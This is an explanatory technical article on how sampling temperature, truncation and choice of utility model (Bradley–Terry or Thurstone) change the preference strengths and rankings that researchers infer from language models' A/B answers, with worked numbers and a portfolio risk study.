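# How sampling temperature and truncation affect the preference strength inferred from language model choices

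## From a model's answer to a preference score

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. To find out what a model prefers, researchers often ask it to choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B, by answering with one letter. They repeat the question many times and use the proportion of each answer to measure preference strength, meaning how much more the model values one outcome than the other. Psychologists and economists have long studied human preferences in a similar way, but a language model's answers also depend on the sampler, the software that picks an answer from the model's probabilities. The researcher controls the sampler's settings, which affect the proportions.

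### One forced choice

A forced choice is a prompt that requires the model to pick one of the listed options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives an example in which the model must choose the portfolio it prefers by replying with only "A" or "B". Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

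The reply is a single token. Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text: words, parts of words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. For the next position in the text, the model computes one raw score for every token in that vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

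P(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the logit for "A" is 12.847, the logit for "B" is 12.000, and the next highest, for "The", is 6.000. Softmax gives "A" a probability of about 70%, "B" about 30%, and "The" less than 0.1%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio of the probability of "A" to that of "B" depends only on the gap between their two logits. Here the gap is 0.847, so the ratio is exp(0.847), which is about 2.33, or 7 to 3.

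In the last step, the sampler draws one token at random according to the probabilities, and that token is the model's answer. The logits for an identical prompt are the same each time, apart from small numerical variations on some hardware. So when a model answers the same one-letter question with "A" one time and "B" another, the difference normally comes from the draw.

Decoding settings determine how the sampler draws each token. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero before the draw and rescales the rest to sum to one.

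### From repeated answers to log-odds

Ask the portfolio question twenty times at temperature 1, and a typical result would be fourteen answers of "A" and six of "B". These shares, 70% and 30%, are the choice split. Shares are awkward to compare, because a move from 50% to 60% and a move from 89% to 99% are both ten points, while the second turns odds of about 8 to 1 into odds of 99 to 1. Researchers therefore often convert the split into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two shares:

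log-odds of A over B = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = ln(7/3) = 0.847

Log-odds are zero at an even split and change sign when the options are swapped. At temperature 1 and without truncation, the log-odds of the underlying probabilities equal the difference between the two logits, which is why 0.847 appears again. Buchanan and Foster calculate this difference directly from the logits of open-weight models, whose internal computation anyone can inspect. For proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, they estimate the same difference from repeated sampled answers, as one would with human subjects.

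Preference estimates from sampled answers are noisy. If fourteen answers out of twenty favour A, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 48% to 85%, so twenty answers are barely enough to distinguish a moderate preference from none. If all twenty favour A, the estimated log-odds are infinite, even though the data show only that the gap is large.

Some answers fit neither option. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of whether measured preferences affect how models behave, counts each reply that its software cannot parse as half a vote for each option. This moves the recorded split closer to 50/50. If the software cannot parse a fifth of the replies and the rest divide 70/30, the recorded split is 66/34 and the log-odds fall from 0.847 to 0.663.

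### From many pairs to one number per option

Comparing one pair of options gives only the gap between those two. For hundreds of options, researchers use a utility model, which assigns each option a number so that the difference between any two numbers predicts how often the language model picks each option. The two common kinds of utility model differ only in the curve that converts this difference into a probability.

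The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve. If u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of options x and y, then

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

This is softmax with two entries, and the difference in utility equals the log-odds. A 70/30 split means a difference of 0.847.

The Thurstone model starts from a picture of noisy judgement. Each option has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser takes whichever option happens to come out higher. If the two utilities vary independently,

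P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Bradley–Terry fits the same picture with noise of another shape. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets out, adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to fixed utilities yields the logistic form, and normal noise yields Thurstone's.

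Computing a score from the Thurstone formula requires choosing the size of the noise. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps, follows a classical convention and gives every option a variance of one half, so the difference between two options has a variance of 1. A 70/30 split then gives a score of Φ⁻¹(0.70) = 0.524. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which measures preferences in language models, sets σ to 1 for every option, so the same split gives a score of 0.742.

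| Choice split | Log-odds (Bradley–Terry) | Thurstone, variance ½ each | Thurstone, variance 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0.847 | 0.524 | 0.742 |
| 90/10 | 2.197 | 1.282 | 1.812 |
| 99/1 | 4.595 | 2.326 | 3.290 |

All of these columns describe the same behaviour, so a utility difference of 0.847 has no meaning without the model and convention behind it. The scale parameter multiplies a difference in utility to give log-odds. Choices alone cannot separate this parameter from the size of the utilities, because doubling all the utilities and halving the parameter predicts the same answers. The zero point is also arbitrary, since the formulas use only differences in utility.

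A utility model fits one set of utilities to all the pairs, so the splits on some pairs constrain what it can predict for others. Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry adds the two log-odds, gets 1.695, and predicts that x beats z in about 84% of answers; Thurstone with equal variances predicts about 85%. If the observed figure is 55%, no set of utilities fits all three pairs well under either model, and the fitted utilities are a compromise. Fitting the pairs together also helps when a pair is unanimous. A 20–0 split alone sets no upper limit on the utility gap between two options, but less lopsided splits that link them through intermediate options usually do.

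### The procedure in *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined these pieces in the form that many later studies copy. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a list of 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some concern the model itself (it receives a kayak, or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's) and others the world at large (global poverty falls by 10%, an asteroid devastates the Earth). Each prompt contains two of these descriptions, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

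For each pair of outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues collect ten answers with x listed first and ten with y listed first, all at temperature 1.0, and combine the twenty into one split between x and y. They use both orders because models often favour a letter. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever outcome was labelled A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers interpret the constant "A" as a learned way of expressing indifference, and note that utility models predict held-out choices much better after averaging over the two orders.

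That result supports averaging over the two orders more than it supports the interpretation. A fixed bonus on the logit for "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would change the outcome of close comparisons but not lopsided ones. Averaging would remove most of the bonus's effect, whatever its cause. Averaging also makes the split a less direct measure of the logits. If the model chooses x ten times out of ten in one order and four times out of ten in the other, the overall split is 70/30, although neither prompt had a logit gap of 0.847.

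With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to query twenty times each. Mazeika and colleagues choose a subset step by step:

1. They begin with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appears twice, collect the answers, and fit a first Thurstone model.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose fitted means lie close together (the lowest 10% of differences) and whose outcomes have so far had few comparisons (the lowest 20%).
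3. They query a batch of up to 500 such pairs, filling it with random ones if too few qualify, and fit the model again with the new answers.
4. They repeat this until they reach the planned number of comparisons.

The main experiments used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, with twenty answers per pair, or about 179,000 answers per model. The fit estimates 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome, by matching the predicted splits to the observed ones as closely as possible. The selection rule favors pairs that are nearly tied, where the sampled answers are most likely to be mixed, because a mixed split gives the most information about the size of the gap between two outcomes and a unanimous one gives the least.

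The researchers set aside randomly chosen pairs and count how often the fitted utilities predict the model's majority answer. This accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls, so a 51/49 split counts the same as a 99/1 split. A high score therefore supports the ranking of the outcomes but leaves the sizes of the gaps between them largely untested.

Those sizes depend on a normalisation that Mazeika and colleagues do not describe. Because every outcome has its own variance, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes no predictions, so a separate rule must fix the unit. They come closest to giving one in their robustness checks, where they draw random utilities from a range of −3 to 3 to match the scale of their real results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a later work, centres the utilities on zero, which fixes the origin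 but not the unit. *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, an independent programming tutorial based on Mazeika and colleagues' paper, rescales the means to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but this is not evidence of what the original code did.

The choice matters to anyone who reads the means as preference strengths. After such rescaling, two models can show the same gap of 1 between two outcomes but differ in how often they pick the better one. A model in which each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5 picks it 92% of the time, compared with 64% if the standard deviation is 2. This difference comes entirely from the variances, which studies seldom report.

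Mazeika and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 because it is the default in language modelling. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies their method to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about schooling, keeps the default to capture typical model behaviour. Both are reasonable conventions, but neither justifies attributing the noise at this setting to the model's preferences.

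In a study of people, the noise in the Thurstone model represents differences between people and the fact that the same person may judge differently on a second occasion. Buchanan and Foster show that when a language model answers with one token, the random part of the choice is decoding noise, whose size the temperature sets. The researcher who asked for twenty answers at temperature 1 could have asked for them at 0.5, or truncated the less likely letter, and entered a different split into the same formulas. The inferred preference strength therefore depends partly on the sampler settings.

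## How temperature rescales preference strength

When a model answers with one token, the effect of temperature on the choice split follows directly from the softmax formula. Let z(A) and z(B) be the logits of the two answers. With every logit divided by the temperature T, softmax gives

P(A) = exp(z(A)/T) / sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j

The probability of "B" has the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio of the two:

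P(A) / P(B) = exp( (z(A) − z(B)) / T )

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of A over B = (z(A) − z(B)) / T

The logit gap depends on the model and the prompt, while the researcher chooses the temperature T. Halving T doubles the log-odds and so squares the odds. In the invented portfolio example, the logit gap is 0.847, so the odds are 7 to 3 at T = 1 and 49 to 9 at T = 0.5.

| Temperature | Log-odds | Odds of A over B | Share of A | Share of B |
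|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.389 | 29.6 to 1 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.695 | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 0.847 | 2.3 to 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 0.424 | 1.5 to 1 | 60.4% | 39.6% |

Option A leads at every temperature because dividing the logit gap by a positive number cannot change its sign, but the size of the lead depends on the temperature. If the logits stay the same, a researcher who asks the question twenty times should expect about nineteen answers of "A" at a temperature of 0.25 and about twelve at a temperature of 2.

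The formula describes only the relative probabilities of "A" and "B", but high temperatures also raise the chance of drawing some other token. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit of −5. Together they receive about 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1 but 89% at temperature 2, because there are so many of them. The valid answers still split 60.4/39.6, but if the researcher counts each invalid reply as half a vote for each option, the recorded split is about 51/49.

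The result is exact for a single prompt with one token per answer. When answers are longer, or choices are pooled across several prompts, temperature can even change which option the model chooses most often.

### Temperature as the size of a random error

The Bradley–Terry model amounts to fixed utilities plus Gumbel noise, which economists call a random utility model. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's sampler has exactly this form. For each token i, write

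U(i) = u(i) + T × ε(i)

where u(i) is the token's logit and the errors ε(i) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest total is then token i with exactly the probability that softmax gives it at temperature T. The proof uses the fact that a standard Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)):

1. Fix the error of token i at some value e. Token j has a lower total than token i if its own error is below e + (u(i) − u(j))/T, which happens with probability exp( −exp(−e) × exp((u(j) − u(i))/T) ).
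2. The errors are independent, so the probability that every other token has a lower total is the product of these terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.
3. Now average over all values of e, weighting each by the Gumbel density, exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)). The second factor of the density supplies the term for token i itself. Let K be the sum of exp((u(j) − u(i))/T) over all tokens, and substitute t = exp(−e). The average becomes the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.
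4. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u(i)/T) turns it into the softmax probability of token i.

Temperature therefore scales the error. A standard Gumbel draw has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so at temperature 1 the error on each answer is typically larger than the logit gap of 0.847, and B often comes out ahead. At temperature 0.25 the standard deviation falls to 0.32, and B seldom comes out ahead.

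*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a paper on generating varied answers from one model, derives the same equality between noise scale and temperature. It also notes that temperature sampling draws fresh errors at every token, unlike a method that draws one set and reuses it. The error behind one answer therefore does not affect the next, whereas a tired or distracted person may make similar mistakes throughout a session.

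Any method of drawing from the softmax probabilities gives the same distribution as adding Gumbel errors, so the sampler does not have to add them. In practice, it draws using a random-number generator. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that fixing the model, prompt, decoding rule, numerical environment and generator state also fixes the output.

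A researcher studying an open-weight model can read the utilities u(i) directly and knows the distribution of the errors because the sampler imposes it. An economist studying human subjects observes neither the utilities nor the errors, and has to assume a distribution for the errors to estimate the utilities.

### What sampled choices can identify

Treating logits as utilities leaves open what one unit of logit is worth. Buchanan and Foster therefore add a second equation:

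u(i) = κ × V(i) + ζ

Here V(i) is the value of option i in some meaningful unit, such as percentage points of investment return. The term ζ is common to all tokens in a prompt and cancels from every comparison. The scale parameter κ says how many logits one unit of value is worth. Combining this with the temperature formula gives

log-odds of A over B = (κ/T) × (V(A) − V(B))

The probabilities of sampled answers depend on κ and T only through the ratio κ/T. For example, a model with κ = 1 sampled at a temperature of 0.5 has the same choice probabilities for every pair of options as a model with κ = 2 sampled at a temperature of 1. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell a model that distinguishes sharply between options from one that distinguishes weakly but is sampled at a lower temperature, no matter how many answers they collect.

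Discrete choice econometrics, the study of how people choose among a fixed set of options, ran into this problem long before language models. Its starting point is a theorem that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, restate it. Suppose that each option has some chance of beating any other, and that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Then there is a number v for each option such that the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(v), and those numbers are unique apart from an added constant. Daniel McFadden gave the formula its random utility interpretation in the 1970s and called it conditional logit. (In that field "logit" usually means the choice model or the log-odds, not a raw score.)

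Luce's v has a definite unit only because it already includes the noise. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate it into a stable utility u and a noise level λ, so that v = u/λ when the chooser has no initial bias. This makes the unit of utility arbitrary again. λ falls as a person has longer to decide. They illustrate this with someone who must pick among QR codes and receives one euro for each black square in the chosen code. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and always takes the code with 248, whether the next best has 242 or 24. The choices then reveal the ranking but not the size of the differences. Under time pressure the person makes mistakes, but fewer when the difference is large, so the error rate helps reveal preference strength. A language model at temperature zero resembles the person with unlimited time, because its answers show which logit is higher but not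 by how much.

In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, the noise level does not divide the initial bias towards some options, so longer deliberation makes that bias matter less. In a language model, by contrast, a bias towards answering "A" is part of the logit, so temperature divides it along with everything else. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 0.2 logits and gives the letter "A" a bonus of 0.5. When x is labelled "B", the model favours "A" by 0.3 logits at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature makes it choose "A", and therefore y, more often.

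Differences in noise can therefore mislead researchers who compare groups. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace the econometric study of unequal noise to the early 1990s, citing Swait and Louviere among others. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models of choice surveys in which two groups have the same preferences but different error variances. An analyst who assumed equal variances would find larger coefficients in the less noisy group and might conclude that its members cared more about everything. Davis and colleagues also cite Hess and Rose's (2012) warning that models built to separate noise from preference may fail to do so.

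Fixing the utility scale by convention removes part of the difficulty. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) sets the utility of the worst consequence in an experiment to 0 and the best to 1, then estimates a sensitivity parameter that corresponds to κ/T. The resulting sensitivities are comparable only between experiments that use the same set of consequences, because a utility of 1 could represent three dollars in one experiment and a cured disease in another.

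Even a correctly fixed scale can mislead if the utility formula is poorly suited to additive noise. Buchanan and Foster cite a warning by Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) about estimating risk aversion, the degree to which a chooser gives up expected gain to avoid uncertainty. One example uses a standard utility function, −exp(−rx), in which a higher r means more risk aversion, with κ/T = 20 and a choice between 2 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 4. The share choosing the safe option reaches about 78% near r = 1.4, then falls back towards 50% as r grows, because all the utilities shrink towards zero and the gap between them becomes small relative to the noise. As a result, r = 0.63 and r = 3 both produce a 61/39 split, so that split can't distinguish a moderately cautious chooser from an extremely cautious one. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by choosing a formula for V in which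 the gap changes steadily with the risk parameter.

### Which quantities survive a change of temperature

Temperature divides every log-odds by the same number, so it does not change certain quantities, including the ranking of options and the indifference point, where two options are equally attractive. If a researcher raises a sum of money until a model is evenly split between the money and a car, the logit gap at that sum is zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. So the measured value of the car in dollars does not depend on temperature.

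Temperature also leaves ratios of utility differences unchanged. Suppose that at temperature 1 a Bradley–Terry fit places x above y by 0.8 and y above z by 1.2. At temperature 0.5 the gaps become 1.6 and 2.4, and the first is still two thirds of the second. Trade-off rates, such as how much extra return offsets added risk in a model's choices, are also unchanged because each is a ratio of two coefficients that temperature divides by the same factor.

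Measures of absolute preference strength change with temperature. These include the choice split, the log-odds, and the size of a fitted utility gap. Temperature can also change whether a preference counts as strong under a fixed threshold, such as 80%. The 70/30 preference in the example meets that threshold at a temperature of 0.5 but not at 1.

Comparisons of preference strength between models are also unreliable, even at the same temperature, because κ can still differ. If one model chooses an option 95% of the time and another 60%, both at temperature 1, the first may value the option more, or it may have a larger κ, so that the same difference in value produces a larger logit gap.

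### The portfolio study

Buchanan and Foster's experiment shows how large the differences in κ can be. They tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models in June 2026, choosing versions that answer without a reasoning stage. Five of the twelve, including GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models, date from 2024. Each prompt offered two portfolios in the format described earlier and ended with "I choose Option", so the next token would be the answer. They kept the temperature at 1 and disabled truncation.

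The 170 portfolios came from a grid with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which gives 14,365 possible pairs. For the estimates, the researchers excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, since every sensible chooser would agree on those. An algorithm then selected pairs one at a time, always adding the one that would most help a regression separate the effect of return from the effect of risk. Open-weight models received 680 pairs and proprietary models 400, with each pair shown in both orders.

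The utility formula is

V = μ − β × R, with R = σ² + μ²

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (both in percent), and β measures risk aversion. A β of zero means that the model considers only the expected return. Because μ enters with a coefficient of 1, the unit of V is one percentage point of return, and κ is the number of logits that one such point is worth.

The first of the two estimators works on logits. For each pair, Buchanan and Foster take the logit gap in the original order, subtract the gap in the swapped order and halve the result, which removes any constant bonus for a letter. They then fit a linear regression:

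corrected logit gap = κ × (difference in μ) − κβ × (difference in R)

The coefficient on μ gives κ. Dividing the other coefficient by κ and reversing the sign gives β. Neither value depends on temperature, because the logits are computed before temperature is applied.

The second estimator uses sampled answers and is used for the proprietary models. Each model is queried 20 times on each of the 800 prompts, giving 16,000 answers. A logistic regression on those answers has coefficients κ/T and −κβ/T. Their ratio again gives β because T cancels, but recovering κ requires multiplying the first coefficient by T.

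The table lists both estimates for each model. The last column shows the share of answers that the fitted formula, using these estimates, predicts for the riskier of two portfolios at temperature 1, ignoring any bonus for a letter. The riskier portfolio has a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, and the other has a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation.

| Model | Scale κ | Risk aversion β | Predicted share for the riskier portfolio |
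|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | over 99% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.393 | 0.004 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 82% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.284 | 0.005 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.008 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 | 69% |
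| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.011 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 | 53% |

All twelve models are risk averse. Across them, β varies by a factor of nearly four and the scale κ by a factor of 38. Under the fitted formula, the riskier portfolio in the last column's pair is better by 5.1 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 31B and by 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's preference is therefore about 1.6 times as strong as Llama's in units of return, but 62 times as strong in log-odds (7.60 against 0.12). Ranking the models by how often they picked the riskier portfolio would mostly rank them by κ.

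Changing the temperature could erase or reverse that difference. At a temperature of about 0.016, Llama 3.1 8B would have the same split on this pair as Gemma 4 31B has at a temperature of 1.

The formula fits some models better than others. It explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in logit gaps for the open-weight models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding measure for sampled answers, pseudo-R², is only 0.425, so a single κ and β leave much of its behaviour unexplained. The κ estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a standard error of 0.192, so its exact rank is uncertain. The Llama 3.1 8B figures are based on 200 pairs because the researchers' filters removed the rest.

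The trade-off rate β is algebraically independent of temperature, but it can still depend on how the researcher phrases the question. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same pairs in a compact format, the estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 (marked risk aversion) to 0.0002 (almost none), and the estimate for Ministral 3 8B fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. The estimate for Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings.

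The scale κ also changed when the wording stayed the same. For all seven open-weight models, it was higher when the researchers drew pairs at random from the grid than when they used the algorithm's selection. It rose from 1.482 to 2.027 for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.632 to 0.873 for Qwen 3 14B. The random pairs tend to be less extreme, so one explanation is that logit gaps grow less than proportionally with differences in value. If so, κ is an average over the sampled pairs rather than a constant of the model, and two studies of the same model at the same temperature could produce different estimates of preference strength by using different pairs.

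κ also changed when Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering. It rose from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.311 to 0.608 for Qwen 3 8B, but barely changed for Gemma 2 9B. Risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two.

A training experiment gives the clearest evidence that scale and risk attitude are separate properties. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same, nearly risk-neutral β of 0.0001, but with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. On pairs the models had not seen in training, the estimator recovered scales of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. The copies were trained to make the same trade-off between risk and return, yet at temperature 1 they would split their choices very differently. Sampling the copy with a scale of 4 at temperature 4 would make it answer like the copy with a scale of 1 at temperature 1.

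### Undoing a known temperature

A researcher who knows T and did not truncate can recover the logit gap by multiplying the measured log-odds by T. For example, a split of 84.5/15.5 at T = 0.5 has log-odds of 1.695, and a split of 60.4/39.6 at T = 2 has log-odds of 0.424. Both give a logit gap of about 0.847. This makes results from studies at different temperatures comparable, provided that the studies report the temperature and each answer is a single token.

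The correction is less reliable with real samples. At a temperature of 0.25, the example model has a 96.7% chance of answering "A", so just over half of all experiments with twenty answers will produce only "A". The estimated log-odds are then infinite, and multiplying them by 0.25 leaves them infinite. High temperatures produce mixed answers, but the correction multiplies the sampling error along with the log-odds. With twenty answers, the standard error of the recovered gap is about 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.49 at 1, and 0.91 at 2, where it is larger than the gap itself.

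The best temperature for estimating a gap therefore depends on the gap's size. Small gaps are easier to measure at low temperatures and large ones at high temperatures. Buchanan and Foster's formula for the precision of β reflects both effects, since the variance grows with T²/κ² and pairs with lopsided splits contribute little information. They suggest repeating the estimate at several fixed temperatures to check that β and the corrected κ stay the same. They prove the rescaling rule but do not test it on the proprietary models, because all their sampled results come from a temperature of 1.

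Reading the logits directly avoids these difficulties. One pass through the model gives the exact gap for a prompt, while sampling needs twenty or more queries for a rough estimate. The logits also distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, which would both look unanimous in twenty sampled answers. Since the logits contain no sampling noise, any remaining scatter around the fitted regression shows where the utility formula fails to describe the model.

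### Thurstone scores rescale only roughly

These exact results depend on the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same shape as softmax. Many studies fit a Thurstone model instead, and its scores respond to temperature less regularly. With a variance of one half for each option, a 70/30 split gives a score of 0.524. If Thurstone scores followed the same rule as log-odds, the score would double to 1.05 at a temperature of 0.5 and double again to 2.10 at 0.25. Converting the actual splits gives other values:

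| Temperature | Choice split | Thurstone score | 0.524 divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.7/3.3 | 1.84 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 84.5/15.5 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 70/30 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 60.4/39.6 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The two curves nearly coincide, apart from a constant factor, when splits are close to even, but separate in the tails. The normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic, so a moderate Thurstone score can produce a very lopsided split. For extreme splits, the score grows roughly with the square root of the log-odds.

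Ratios of Thurstone differences therefore shift with temperature. If one pair splits 70/30 at temperature 1 and another splits 99/1, the second pair's Thurstone score is 4.4 times the first's. At temperature 0.5, the scores are 1.01 and 3.71, and the ratio falls to 3.7, whereas the ratio of the log-odds is 5.4 at both temperatures. To correct for temperature, researchers should convert the splits to log-odds and multiply by T before fitting a Thurstone model.

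A fit with a separate variance for each option, as in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, can hide the effect of temperature on the utilities, depending on how the researcher sets their scale. When a lower temperature makes the answers more lopsided, the fit can match them either by spreading the means further apart or by shrinking the variances. If the researcher then rescales the means to a standard deviation of 1, the utilities look much the same at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1, and the change appears only in the variances. If the researcher instead fixes the variances at 1, the utilities nearly double when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5.

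## When temperature changes the ranking too

Temperature never reverses the order of two tokens in a single prompt, but most published preference results combine more than two tokens. A researcher may count several tokens as the same answer, average over differently worded prompts, take a mean rating, or let the model write before it answers. The reported figure then mixes probabilities that respond differently to temperature, so an option that leads at one temperature can trail at another.

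### Several tokens for one option

Many vocabularies contain more than one token for a letter, such as "A" and " A" with a leading space. Answer parsers normally count both as option A. If the probabilities are 0.30 for "A", 0.25 for " A" and 0.45 for "B", option A receives 55% of the answers at temperature 1.

Temperature rescales each token separately, before the probabilities for each option are added up. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, option A has 0.0900 + 0.0625 = 0.1525 and option B has 0.2025, so A's share is 43%. Greedy decoding always picks "B", the most likely single token, so A's share is zero. B leads at every temperature below about 0.71. Higher temperatures raise A's share, which is 61% at temperature 2 and approaches two thirds as temperature increases, because two of the three tokens stand for A.

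Multiplying the log-odds by T does not undo the temperature here. The split at temperature 0.5 has log-odds of −0.284 for A, and multiplying by 0.5 gives −0.142, while the true log-odds at temperature 1 are 0.201. Researchers can avoid the error by undoing the temperature for each token before adding the probabilities of tokens that mean the same answer. This requires a record of the exact tokens, because the parsed answers don't show which version of "A" the model produced.

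Brand names can split in the same way. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose a brand of diapers. In most answers that named Pampers, the name was in bold and began with the token "P", while in others it was in plain text and began with "Pamp".

### Averages over prompts

Researchers often ask the same question in several wordings or option orders and average the results. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model chooses option X over option Y in 90% of answers to one prompt and 45% of answers to each of two others. X averages 60%, so it ranks above Y. Under greedy decoding, the model always chooses X on the first prompt and Y on the other two, so X's average falls to 33% and the ranking reverses. This happens because greedy decoding ignores the size of the lead on each prompt, so X's large lead on one no longer outweighs its narrow losses on the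 other two.

This reversal happens only below a temperature of about 0.18. X still averages 59.7% at 0.5 and 54% at 0.25. A study would therefore find the same winner at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1, but a different one with greedy decoding.

With exactly two prompts of equal weight, no positive temperature can reverse the lead. X's average share is above half when its log-odds in one prompt are larger than the log-odds against it in the other, and temperature divides both by the same number. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders of each pair, so temperature changes the size of the majority but not which option has it, apart from sampling error. For example, shares of 90% and 30% average 60% at temperature 1, but under greedy decoding they become 100% and 0%, which average to an exact tie.

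A ranking built from many pairs can change with temperature even if the majority choice in each pair stays the same. Suppose x beats z in 95% of answers, y beats z in 60%, and y beats x in 55%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers on all three pairs ranks options by their total share of wins, so x comes first with 0.95 + 0.45 = 1.40, and y has 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. Under greedy decoding, y wins both of its comparisons and moves to the top. The ranking can change in this way because no set of utilities fits all three percentages exactly.

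### Average ratings

Some studies ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and compare the averages. Suppose the probabilities of the five ratings for one item are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40. The mean at temperature 1 is

1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.85

A second item that the model always rates 4 therefore ranks higher. At temperature 0.5, the first item's mean rises to 4.34 and it overtakes the second. Under greedy decoding, the first item gets a 5 every time. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.8, which is close enough to 1 that two ordinary studies could use temperatures on either side of the change.

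| Temperature | Mean of the first item | Mean of the second item |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.47 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.85 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.34 | 4 |
| Greedy | 5 | 4 |

Lower temperatures move the mean towards the most likely rating, and higher ones move it towards the middle of the scale. The most likely rating is 5 at every temperature, but the median rises from 4 at temperature 1 to 5 at temperature 0.5.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) examined this effect on 35 questions from the World Values Survey. They used 12 models, including versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemma 4, to simulate answers in ten countries. The questions, on subjects such as confidence in the police and the importance of religion, had scales of three to ten points. In the main method, the researchers gave the model a persona, a short description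 of one real respondent's values, and read the probability of each permitted answer from the model's output. They then averaged over many personas to predict the country's mean.

Lowering the temperature from the default of 1 to 0.3, which Miranda and Balbi had used in an earlier simulation, moved the predicted means further from the human means under every prompting method. This confirms that temperature affects mean ratings in practice, but the errors only measure distance from the human means, not how many items change places in the ranking.

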